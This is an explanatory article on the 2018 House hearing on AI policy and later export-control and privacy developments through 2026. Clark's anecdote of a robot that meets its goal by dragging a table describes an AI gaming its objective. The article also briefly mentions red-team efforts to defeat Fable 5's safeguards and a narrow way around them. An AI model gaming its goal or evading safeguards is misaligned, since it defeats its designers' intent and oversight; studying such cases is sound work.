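# "Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part III": the April 2018 House hearing on AI and public policy

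## The hearing and what each witness asked of government

"Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part III" was a congressional hearing on what the United States government should do about artificial intelligence (AI). The Subcommittee on Information Technology, part of the House of Representatives' Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, held it in Washington on April 18, 2018. It was the last of three hearings on the subject. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). Four witnesses testified. Gary Shapiro spoke for the consumer technology industry, Jack Clark for the research company OpenAI, and Terah Lyons for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include both technology companies and civil liberties groups. The fourth witness, Ben Buchanan, was a researcher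 at Harvard University. Each had five minutes for an opening statement before questions, and the session lasted 95 minutes.

The witnesses mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples, so a programmer does not have to write every rule. Buchanan, in *Prepared Testimony*, said such systems depend on data, computing power and learning algorithms, the procedures that turn the data into a working model. Nearly all the uses discussed were narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as finding tumors in scans. General AI, which would work across many kinds of task, did not yet exist and was discussed only briefly.

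### What a subcommittee hearing can do

*Types of Committee Hearings*, a Congressional Research Service report, distinguishes four kinds of congressional hearing. Legislative hearings deal with a bill or a possible bill, oversight hearings with the work of federal agencies, investigative hearings with suspected wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings with the president's nominees. The kinds overlap, and the April 2018 hearing fits none of them cleanly, since there was no bill under consideration, no agency official testified, and nobody was accused of wrongdoing. It came closest to an early legislative hearing, at which members collect ideas before anyone has written a bill and after which the committee need not draft one.

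Hurd's subcommittee was also poorly placed to draft legislation. The House Oversight Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2017) gave it oversight jurisdiction over emerging technologies, privacy, cybersecurity and the government's purchases of information technology. Three of the committee's six subcommittees also had legislative jurisdiction, a standing authority over bills on at least some of their subjects, but Hurd's did not. It could debate and amend a bill if the chair of the full committee sent it one, but the bill would then go back to the full committee. A subcommittee normally cannot report directly to the House, according to the *Committees* chapter of House Practice, the chamber's procedural manual. Even an official oversight report needed a majority vote of the full committee before it could be printed. The subcommittee could question people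 under oath, put their answers on the public record and make recommendations to those with more power.

### The series and its setting

The first hearing, on February 14, 2018, had witnesses from the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its transcript, the first in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) series, Hurd said he wanted a clear idea of what it would take for the United States to remain the world leader in AI. On March 7, officials from four federal bodies, including the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, discussed how agencies were funding, buying and using the technology. The first aim in Hurd's *Opening Statement* (2018) that day was for AI to make people's dealings with the federal government quicker, cheaper and more secure.

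The third hearing in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) series turned to policy. On its web page for the hearing, the committee said that the hearings had focused on "one central question": what role the government should have in the challenges and opportunities that AI presents. It listed bias, ethics, global competitiveness, privacy and transparency as the challenges to consider, and asked about the merits and costs of government action.

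Privacy was the most pressing of these that week. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress the week before, after news broke that a political data firm, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained personal data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without proper permission. A similar firm, LocalBlox, had left 48 million records on an open server, according to *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI's ethical challenges*, FedScoop's news report on the hearing. In February, OpenAI had co-authored a report on the malicious use of AI, and Kelly read from it in her opening statement.

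Six members attended, according to the April transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) series. The Republicans were Hurd, Darrell Issa of California and Justin Amash of Michigan; the Democrats were Kelly, Gerald Connolly of Virginia and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. Amash and Krishnamoorthi do not speak in the transcript, so the other four asked all the questions.

Hurd and Kelly raised different concerns in their opening statements. Hurd first described benefits of AI, such as software that describes the surroundings to people with impaired vision, and then raised the risks of fake videos and farther-reaching cyberattacks. He was more concerned about competition. He said that allies and potential adversaries were both pursuing AI and that American leadership was "not a foregone conclusion". He promised a summary of what the subcommittee had learned, which came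 out that September as a white paper, Hurd and Kelly's *Rise of the machines* (2018).

Kelly, the ranking member, first argued that AI needs large amounts of personal information and that consumers deserved new protections, whether Congress passed laws or companies changed their practices. She also wanted Congress to start work on policies and legislation for workers who might lose their jobs to automation. The chairman spoke more loosely of "steps" to drive AI forward.

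### Four views of government's role

Shapiro was president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body that represented more than 2,200 companies and owned CES, the large annual technology show in Las Vegas. According to the biography attached to *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, the newspaper *The Hill* had named him one of Washington's top lobbyists three years in a row. The association campaigned for skilled immigration, free trade, and lighter regulation and taxes, and Shapiro asked for much the same on behalf of AI.

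His argument was historical. American companies had led the world in the internet age, he wrote, under an arrangement in which private firms took the lead, government supported research and regulators kept a light touch. Other countries had tried to copy the result, and none had succeeded on a significant scale. Light-touch regulation means leaving development to companies and adding rules only where existing law falls short, and there is a good deal to say for it with a technology as unsettled as AI was in 2018. A detailed rule would have fixed in place somebody's guess about where the field was going. Delay has victims too. Shapiro cited a system that analyzes patients' data for anesthesiologists during surgery. When the University of Michigan's health system tested it, he wrote, heart attacks and kidney failure fell significantly and the average hospital stay shortened by a day. (He gave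 no figures for the fall in heart attacks, and this was a single health system.)

China had announced a plan for a $150 billion AI industry by 2030, but Shapiro wrote that the United States did not need a "high-profile top-down initiative" from Washington to lead in AI. He wrote that it needed to let talented foreigners, especially those with degrees from American universities, work and start companies in the country. It also needed to keep trade in components open, discourage frivolous patent lawsuits and retrain workers. In his spoken statement, he changed the formula slightly, replacing government research with "a qualified talent pool".

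Shapiro did want Washington to set goals. When Hurd asked who in government should steer investment in AI, Shapiro replied that the country first had to agree on what it wanted, and he offered high-definition television as the model. He said the goal had been to have the best system in the world, and private industry met it without government money. Shapiro had led the industry through that transition, so this is a participant's account. He later suggested a goal of halving road deaths by a set date. Such goals are compatible with his dislike of top-down programs because companies would decide how to meet them. When Issa pressed him on why companies had not agreed on standard privacy notices, Shapiro conceded that industry sometimes acts out of concern that government will. If so, voluntary standards depend partly on the threat of compulsory ones, and a government that promised never to go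 beyond a light touch would weaken them.

Lyons also represented companies, but through the Partnership on AI, whose members included universities and advocacy groups. Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership, and by April 2018 it had more than 50 member organizations on three continents. For-profit and nonprofit members had equal representation on its board, which included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation as well as from large companies. Lyons had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), she stressed that the Partnership was not a lobbying organization.

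Its purpose was to work out best practices: agreed ways of developing, testing and using AI responsibly. The first three working groups dealt with

- AI in settings where safety is critical, such as healthcare and transportation;
- fairness, transparency and accountability;
- labor and the economy.

A company member and a nonprofit member co-chaired each group. The rationale is that nobody has all the relevant knowledge. Engineers know how a system works but often know little about the courtroom or hospital that will use it, and the people it affects seldom have a say in its design. Lyons argued that a divide between those who build AI and those who live with its effects would slow progress and cause harm, and that good intentions were not enough to prevent that. She mainly asked Congress to support conversations of this kind and to be willing to take part in them. The Partnership would in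 turn give policymakers and the public the information they needed to hold technologists to account.

Getting fifty organizations to agree takes time, and in April 2018 the Partnership could offer Congress a process but few conclusions. Hurd asked how far off general AI was. Lyons said that the Partnership had not formulated a view and that its members disagreed, and then offered her own guess of "probably decades". (Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech had been similarly skeptical at the first hearing.) When Hurd asked whether governments should allow algorithms that predict who will commit a crime, she again began by saying that the Partnership had no formal position yet. She had no specific comment on limiting the liability of companies that follow good practice. The Partnership did have eight tenets, which committed members to such things as protecting privacy and making AI systems understandable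 to people. But they were very general, and Lyons told Hurd that turning them into something developers could practice was still a central project.

Clark was the strategy and communications director of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company whose stated goal was to make sure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. He shared Shapiro's doubts about regulation, but not mainly out of Shapiro's fear that rules would hold companies back. He thought the technology was developing too fast for the existing rules to work. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) asked for norms, investment in people and measurement.

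Norms are shared, non-binding expectations among developers about what is acceptable to build, publish or deploy. Clark wanted government to help form them and then to follow them in its own use of AI. He wrote that once researchers had settled on conventions, these could become "templates for law" and make later regulation easier to apply. As a small example, he attached OpenAI's new charter, a public list of commitments, and urged other private developers to make public commitments too.

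Clark asked the government to pay for more doctoral fellowships in AI, including for students from abroad, and to spend more on retraining workers elsewhere in the economy. He cited the University of California at Berkeley, which received 474 applications for doctoral study in AI in 2011 and had room for 13 students. By 2018 it had 2,229 applications and admitted 46, so the admission rate fell from about 2.7 percent to 2.1 percent even though the number of places more than tripled. Companies were also hiring academics away from the universities that would have to teach the next group of students. Clark's organization hired AI researchers and so had an interest in a larger supply of them, but all four witnesses agreed, when Kelly asked, that too few people had the skills to build and secure AI systems.

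Clark used "measurement" to mean that government should track and forecast what AI systems can do and how they affect society. This request, too, was close to his own work, since he helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford-linked project that gathers data on the field. It was also the request that other witnesses took up most, with Shapiro and Buchanan both discussing it in their own answers.

Buchanan was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, where he studied how nations use cybersecurity and AI. He did not represent an industry or a membership organization. If his testimony reflected any self-interest, it was an academic's usual interest in more research on his own subjects. He was also the witness most willing to criticize companies.

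Buchanan argued that better AI strengthens the incentive to collect personal data, because machine learning systems generally improve with more data. Much of the data that might be useful is private. Once someone has collected it, hackers may steal it, insiders may misuse it, and the collector may use it for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The collector gets the benefit while much of the harm falls on other people, which is a reason to doubt that companies will fix the problem unprompted. Technical protections existed, but Buchanan wrote that companies used them too seldom, especially where they conflicted with short-term financial interests. At the hearing he said that an organization that cannot protect data should not collect it.

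He also wanted the United States to lead in research on AI security and safety. Security research concerns attackers who mislead a learning system, for instance by tampering with its training data. Safety research is meant to ensure that a system in use continues to do what its designers intended and poses no unexpected threats. He thought researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of both.

Buchanan said three times that technology cannot replace policy, first in his opening statement, then when Kelly asked whether AI could stop crime online, and again when Hurd asked how to detect bias. He made the point most clearly when he told Hurd that someone has to decide what counts as bias before software can test a system for it, and that this is a judgment about fairness that computing cannot settle. He was much less definite about which policies he wanted.

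### Hurd's last question

Hurd closed by giving the witnesses thirty seconds each to say what they wanted next from the subcommittee and Congress. After two answers opened with thanks, he told Clark and Shapiro that they were not allowed to thank him. He said the witnesses were the ones who should be thanked, because the past couple of weeks had shown how many members of both chambers were unfamiliar with basic things like social media.

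Buchanan asked members to keep promoting public conversations about AI and to adopt the academic habit of working on subjects that are important but not urgent. He said many questions about AI would never be the most urgent matter in a given week, but would then arrive very quickly. Lyons asked for more exchange between people who build technology and those who govern it, and offered the Partnership's members as a resource. Clark hoped that further discussions would produce specific things for government to measure, with competitions built around them.

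Shapiro made the most concrete requests. He asked the subcommittee to hold hearings outside Washington, in places like Massachusetts or at CES, his own association's trade show. He said agencies buying AI should specify the results they want, not the technical details. Since Congress "may not easily get legislation", he suggested it pass a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without the force of law, that set a national goal such as cutting road deaths.

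None of the four witnesses asked for a specific regulatory statute. When Kelly asked Buchanan how Congress could encourage companies to adopt stronger safeguards for personal data, he suggested starting with better measurement of how American companies store, secure and process it. The firmer legal ideas came from Issa, who raised export controls on AI and limits on liability. Some of the witnesses' requests, including Clark's fellowships and Shapiro's changes to patent law, would have needed Congress to act, but neither of those would have placed a duty on AI developers. No witness in April named a pending bill. At the first hearing, Intel's witness had also asked lawmakers for "a light touch" but endorsed two pending bills by name, one to open up federal data and one to have the Labor Department study AI's effect on jobs.

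## Whether norms, measurement or export controls could limit misuse

The warning about cyberattacks that Kelly and Connolly both quoted at the hearing came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that Clark had helped write. The report examined how people might deliberately do harm with technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It grouped the dangers into digital security (automated hacking and fraud), physical security (drones, autonomous weapons and attacks that make self-driving cars crash) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked video).

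A fraudulent email written for one person works better than a generic one, but somebody skilled has to research the victim and write it, so criminals could not send such emails in bulk. Software that does the research and writing could remove that limit. From this reasoning about cyberattacks and similar arguments, Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. When Connolly asked Clark how worried people should be, Clark answered that AI would also make defenses substantially better, and that it was not yet clear which side would gain more.

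In his written testimony, Clark noted that people had begun using AI software the previous year to put celebrities' faces onto actors in pornographic films, and he warned that somebody could do the same to a politician. He wrote that there was no indication these "deepfakes" had directly harmed anyone, which leaves out the people whose faces appeared in them. He also mentioned hackers adding off-the-shelf AI to their existing methods, and attackers using cleaning robots to carry bombs. More generally, he argued that AI is dual use, meaning that it can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Some software finds tumors in X-rays, and closely related software can be used to watch or target people.

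Buchanan, who had called for more research on AI security and safety, warned that tampering could make a system's results dangerous and that accidents would usually be subtler than the *Terminator* films suggest. He agreed with Clark that nobody knew whether automation would favor hackers or defenders in the long run. Both sides were already automating. At a 2016 DARPA contest, computer systems had attacked and defended against one another live.

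### Issa's question and Clark's answer

Issa asked whether export controls, the legal limits on selling or sending sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad, could keep AI from being misused. According to the transcript published by the House Oversight Committee, he said that people would inevitably turn AI into a weapon and that American companies had a disproportionate share of the tools. He argued that when the country held the same position in satellites and nuclear technology, it put strict controls on dual-use items, but it had not done so for AI. He asked whether the Commerce Department's export official needed specific authority to do so.

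Clark called this a question of "existential importance" and then argued that export controls did not really apply. He gave four reasons:

- AI runs on consumer hardware.
- It takes the form of software.
- It rests on mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country.
- Every country is developing it.

He concluded that there was no specific thing for a government to control. Developers would need shared norms about what is acceptable and what is safe, and somebody would have to track what the systems could do. He admitted that "we don't have the right tool today".

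Issa replied that he must have gone to a different high school. He then asked Clark whether, if all the makers of advanced algorithms lived in countries willing to "play nice in the sandbox", they would have a duty to build in a safety mechanism that prevented clandestine use. Clark agreed that developers had a responsibility to make their tools safe, and said OpenAI and Google had teams working on it. He had begun to discuss the harder problem of getting everyone to use such safeguards when Issa interrupted, and he did not get to finish. Issa said the CIA director had been sent to meet Kim Jong-un because Kim could not be trusted with the tools he had, and that he therefore "might have a different view on the export controls".

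### The hardware turned out to be controllable

Of Clark's four reasons, the one about consumer hardware has held up least well. It fairly described a lot of AI research in 2018, but training the most capable systems came to require large numbers of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. Brundage and colleagues, including Clark, had partly anticipated this in a paper published two months before he testified. They noted that attackers might find hardware costly to obtain even where software was easy to get. Their appendix named computing hardware as an obvious input to monitor, much as inspectors monitor fissile material, though they posed this as a question for research.

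In 2018 Buchanan told Congress that data was the part of AI most vital for policymakers to understand, ahead of computing power and algorithms. In his 2020 paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, he treated computing power as a policy lever of its own and discussed export controls as a way to use it. He was working in the White House in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and he also advised President Biden on AI. The Biden administration made chip controls central to its policy toward China.

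Clark also changed his position. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another AI developer, and in June 2025 he testified to the House select committee on China, whose ranking member, Krishnamoorthi, had also attended the 2018 hearing. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) urged the government to maintain and strengthen export controls on advanced chips to limit the spread of powerful AI. That December his colleague Tarun Chhabra (2025) went further, telling the Senate that access to such chips and to the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from these controls, but the change of view is still striking because Clark had told Issa that no such factor existed.

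It is harder to tell whether the controls have worked. Clark told the committee that they had already limited China's ability to produce advanced chips at scale. He also said that Anthropic had tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about six months behind the American frontier on tasks relevant to national security. That gap could mean that the controls slowed China down or that they barely mattered, since nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

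Chips certainly got past the export controls. At the same 2025 hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, pointed to reports of large-scale smuggling and said the rules had "very glaring gaps". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025), he backed one bill to make advanced chips report their location and another to stop Chinese users from renting them remotely through cloud services. Clark likewise wrote that the controls would work only if the government closed loopholes that Chinese organizations had exploited.

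The United States has loosened its rules on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case (Kozlowskyj 2026, *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*). Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* lists the conditions: exports to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy, sellers must check who their customers are, and the government takes 25 percent of the price. No chips had shipped under the arrangement when Brookings described it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that such sales help Chinese companies make up a shortage of computing power in the short term without keeping them dependent on American chips in the long term.

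### Software, mathematics and the spread of models

Clark's point about software holds for only some models. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. Brundage and colleagues had discussed selling access this way as "central access licensing" and noted that it would let a provider limit harmful use. Keeping the weights private also gives a government something specific to control.

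On June 12, 2026, the US government used that opening to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export control authority of this kind. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

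The government and Anthropic described the reason for the controls differently. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official told Fox Business the company had reacted to security concerns with "recklessness". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details. It understood the concern to be a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed abilities that other public models already had. The government let the company release Mythos 5 with restricted access on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026) wrote in *Why Washington's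 AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable systems remain available elsewhere.

That is close to what Clark told Issa in 2018, although by 2025 he was asking Congress for export restrictions on "certain model weights". In 2026 Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It said government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sees export controls as a way to restrain American developers, whereas Issa was worried about foreign governments.

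No such order can reach a model whose weights are already public. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. It ranked above most American models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of illicit distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one). The 2018 report had warned that an outsider might extract a system's abilities by sending it many inputs and studying the answers, even if the developer never released the system. Distillation is fairly common in the AI industry, but the Trump administration regards the large-scale Chinese efforts as "adversarial" and has threatened sanctions, ChinaTechNews.com reported.

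Clark was right that governments cannot restrict the mathematics taught in high schools, but that education was never enough to build a leading system. It also took skills that few people had. In his opening statement, Clark told members that the field owed its recent success partly to work done 10 to 15 years earlier by people he could count on two hands, and that losing even one such person would be a real problem.

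His remaining reason, that other countries were developing AI too, looks stronger every year. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue much as he did in 2018 that U.S. export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Issa's remedy is further limited against misuse in particular, because chip controls can delay a rival government that wants to train its own models but do not stop a criminal from downloading a finished one.

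### What norms could do

Clark's alternative was to change what developers themselves consider acceptable. He wanted them to examine their work as an attacker would and to hesitate before releasing anything others could easily misuse. As evidence that this could work, he wrote that when researchers exposed bias in AI systems, the operators had usually made substantive changes without any law requiring them to. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because a company that learns its product is biased has customers and a reputation to protect, while a developer indifferent to misuse may lose nothing by ignoring a norm.

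The most unusual promise in the OpenAI charter, which Jack Clark attached to his testimony, was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also said that OpenAI expected security concerns to reduce how much research it published. These were serious commitments, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and the charter named no one who could enforce them.

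Clark testified in 2025 that every leading American developer had by then published a policy committing it to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. DeepSeek, which makes R1, had published no such policy. Anthropic tested an updated version of R1 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. R1 refused four, while two of Anthropic's own models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic was testing a competitor, so it was not a neutral judge, and its own models still answered about half the questions. But the gap suggests that a voluntary norm has little effect beyond the companies that accept it.

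### Measuring AI, and a contest for Medicare

Clark also proposed that government measure AI. In 2018, he said, companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, and researchers had no standard settings in which to test robots. There was little information about where governments and businesses were using AI, and little coordinated study of whether it was ready for fields like healthcare. Policymakers also lacked information about jobs. Clark told Kelly that he could not say how many jobs a region would lose if a factory installed a new industrial robot, because no one had built a good economic model of it.

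Clark suggested having a single agency lead the government's measurement of AI, and thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was a logical choice. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced more than 700 reports. Measurement could give early warning of misuse. Clark told Connolly that if an AI capability was about to cause something "really bad", he wanted an agency to tell people, so that government could write appropriate rules before the harm occurred. He was therefore less opposed to regulation than his answer to Issa suggests.

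Clark favored competitions over other measures. Route Fifty's news report on the hearing noted that DARPA's contests in 2004 and 2005 had helped make driverless cars viable. A contest gives researchers a reason to work on a problem and shows the sponsor what current technology can do. Clark wanted every agency to run its own contests, including some on the safety and predictability of AI systems.

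Hurd tested the idea by asking Clark how he would pick the winner if 50 teams got protected access to Medicare data and tried to solve the problem of overpayments. Clark explained that an AI pursues whatever goal its designers set, so a badly chosen goal leads it to work "mindlessly" toward the wrong thing. He then proposed scoring the teams on how quickly a person got through the system.

But speed is a poor measure of overpayment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims ask for too much money. Clark's score would rank software that approves all 1,000 within a minute, saving Medicare nothing, above software that takes an hour and catches 80 of the bad ones. A better score would count the money saved, subtract a penalty for each valid claim refused, and use claims that auditors had already checked by hand. Clark was improvising, and he did advise Hurd to measure and analyze before setting the goal. Later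 in the hearing he gave an example of the same problem, a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle and that learned to drag the whole table toward itself.

Part of Clark's program now exists at NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Clark said in 2025 that CAISI runs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of models that may threaten national security. Anthropic signed an agreement with NIST in August 2024 and kept full control over whether and when to release its models. Clark wanted Congress to invest more in this testing. He also wanted the government to write its own evaluations and keep them private, so developers could not tailor their models to pass. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute.

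Early warning is only useful if there is an agreed way to act on it. Anthropic says that before it launched Fable 5, the US government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The US government still restricted the model after its release because of a finding whose importance Anthropic disputed. The tests had produced plenty of information, but no law specified what result would justify stopping a release or who should decide.

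### Two forecasts from 2018

Lyons guessed that systems able to handle more general tasks than the narrow AI of 2018 were "probably decades" away. By that description, they arrived within a few years. The models Clark discussed in 2025 could each write software, look for security flaws, answer questions about biology and moderate an online forum. He thought far stronger systems, comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

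The OpenAI charter's definition is harder to meet, and Clark's evidence from 2025 was more mixed on whether models met it. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI model, Claude Opus 4, its most advanced at the time, achieved a median speedup of 200 percent, while an experienced human engineer achieved 400 percent. On the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, models from both Anthropic and DeepSeek outperformed human experts. Lyons was badly wrong about general-purpose systems, but Hurd's question did not distinguish them from a machine that can replace most skilled workers.

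The forecast about cyberattacks has proved more accurate. Brundage and colleagues expected hacking tools to improve on earlier software and eventually to outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time". They also foresaw software that speeds up the discovery of security flaws, which now exists. Clark reported that in Anthropic's tests, the original R1 never solved one difficult hacking exercise, while the May 2025 version solved it about 40 percent of the time. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that publicly available models could find simple vulnerabilities and that defenders used such abilities every day. The company was then arguing against the restrictions on its own model, so it had a reason to call the ability common.

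The 2018 report pointed out that software that looks for flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Better scores on hacking exercises therefore fit the prediction that attacks would become more effective, but they are not evidence that attacks are better targeted or harder to trace. They also don't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, a question Clark and Buchanan could not answer in 2018.

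## Personal data, biased decisions and jobs

In her first round of questions, Kelly asked about data that companies collect for ordinary business and then fail to protect. Her opening statement had mentioned the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, which exposed the personal data of more than 140 million Americans. Buchanan expected AI to make this problem worse by strengthening the incentive to collect data, and he wrote that attempts to anonymize data often work much less well than promised.

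He offered two technical remedies. With on-device processing, a phone runs the AI software itself, so its owner's data need not join everyone else's on a central server. Differential privacy is for organizations that need to learn about a group. It adds calculated random noise to data or results, which keeps totals useful but makes any one person's record hard to make out.

Buchanan explained differential privacy with an example suited to his audience. Suppose somebody asks every member of Congress, "Have you committed a crime?" Each member flips a coin in private. On heads, the member answers truthfully. On tails, the member flips again and lets the second coin decide the answer. (Kelly and Hurd both volunteered that they had not committed a crime, which rather defeats the method.)

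He left out the arithmetic, but it is short. People whose true answer is yes will say yes half the time because of the first coin and another quarter of the time because of the second, so the probability is 3/4. People whose true answer is no can say yes only because of the second coin, with probability 1/4. If *x* people out of 1,000 have a true yes, the expected number of recorded yeses is

3/4 × *x* + 1/4 × (1,000 − *x*) = 250 + *x*/2.

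So 300 recorded yeses imply that about 100 people committed a crime. Nobody can tell who they are from the answers, because about 75 of the yeses come from people who committed a crime and the other 225 from people who did not.

Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other. Differential privacy always sets such a limit, and a designer can tighten it by adding noise, which makes the results less accurate. Buchanan warned Kelly that "the devil's in the details". In the example, the estimate of 100 would typically be off by about 27. Among a million people with the same share of offenders, the estimate of 100,000 would typically be off by fewer than 900, so the method works best for organizations that already have many users. It also fails if someone can ask the same person repeatedly with fresh coins, since a person who says yes three times out of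 four has revealed the true answer.

When Kelly asked why more companies did not use these tools, he said that using them takes great technical skill and that some companies want to see and combine the data because their business depends on it.

### Voluntary standards, the GDPR and safe harbors

Shapiro preferred voluntary standards to a law like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people legal rights over their personal data and was due to take effect the next month. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he said that the GDPR would hurt American and European companies and was "also going to kill people", because a hospital might be unable to send a patient's records to another one nearby. That example was weak, because the GDPR expressly allows the use of health data for medical care. He also pointed out that the United States had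 more than 150 startups worth over a billion dollars and Europe only a handful. The GDPR could not have caused that gap, since it had not yet taken effect, and Shapiro gave several other reasons for it, including the First Amendment.

Shapiro's better argument was that people often gain by giving up information. The supermarket chain Kroger knew everything he bought there, and in return it sent him coupons he valued. His association had also brought together the makers of wearable health devices, who agreed to explain their practices clearly, let customers opt out and sell no information without permission. He knew of no data breach in that field, but that is weak evidence that the companies kept their word, since a company can sell data without being hacked.

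He said that people dealing with other companies were clicking "I agree" on terms they did not understand, and that he had stopped reading the terms himself long ago. He would rather choose among platinum, gold and silver standards of privacy. If he was right, most people online were not making an informed trade like the one he had made with Kroger.

Issa wanted to reward companies that follow good standards with a safe harbor, which would limit their legal liability. Shapiro welcomed the idea and compared it to the law that capped a credit card holder's liability at $50, which had made people comfortable with cards. The comparison works against Shapiro, because the credit card law protected customers, not companies as Issa's proposal would.

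Buchanan supported safe harbors only if the practices really did protect privacy and security, and he thought the practices of 2018 were a long way from that. He said Congress might "lock in the status quo and think our work is done". Issa replied by citing a man who lost a limb on a lathe built about 50 years earlier. He said Congress had to stop people from suing manufacturers under standards that did not exist when they built the machine. That seems fair for a lathe, which its maker no longer controls. But a company that stores personal data still controls it and can improve its security every year, so the example does not answer Buchanan's objection.

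Congress still has not passed a general privacy law to which it could attach a safe harbor. Bills from earlier in the decade, the last of them in 2024, never reached a vote of the full House, according to *SECURE Data Act* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which comes close to Issa's idea. A company that followed a code of conduct approved by the Commerce Department would get a "rebuttable presumption of compliance", meaning that the law would assume it had complied unless someone showed otherwise, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026).

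Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a House panel in June that companies could keep collecting data as they pleased if they disclosed it in a policy that few consumers read (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). In September, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that experts saw almost no chance of a law that year.

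States have acted instead. California passed its consumer privacy law two months after the hearing, and 24 states had such a law by mid-2026, according to Privacy World's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026). Vermont's law, which takes effect in 2028, will make companies disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal information to train large language models, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). The Republican bill would override such state laws.

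### Detecting bias and explaining decisions

Hurd asked how to detect bias in an algorithm. Buchanan said people should first define bias, and that in many cases nobody was looking for it. Clark suggested testing a system on the least represented groups among the people it serves. For example, a city that installs speech recognition on its public information line knows who lives there, so it can test how well the system works for people with unusual accents. He said this would almost always show where the system needs work. He also wanted more kinds of people involved in building systems, because a bias that is obvious to one person may not occur to another. Shapiro made the same argument for diverse teams in his written statement.

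Lyons told Hurd that bias can enter through the data or the design of the algorithm, and can also show up in the results, when a system does outsized harm to people who had no part in building it. Clark's test is a good way to catch a speech system that fails on some accents, because everybody agrees that it should understand all callers. It helps less when people disagree about what result is fair.

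Hurd then asked whether the first rule of ethical AI should be explainability, meaning that people can find out how an algorithm reached its decision. Buchanan said systems that work better are often harder to explain. He said patients might not care how software detects cancer if it does so very well. He thought explanations were vital where bias was a risk, though often hard to get. Lyons had written that developers need to work on systems that can explain their inferences, but told Hurd there was no easy answer.

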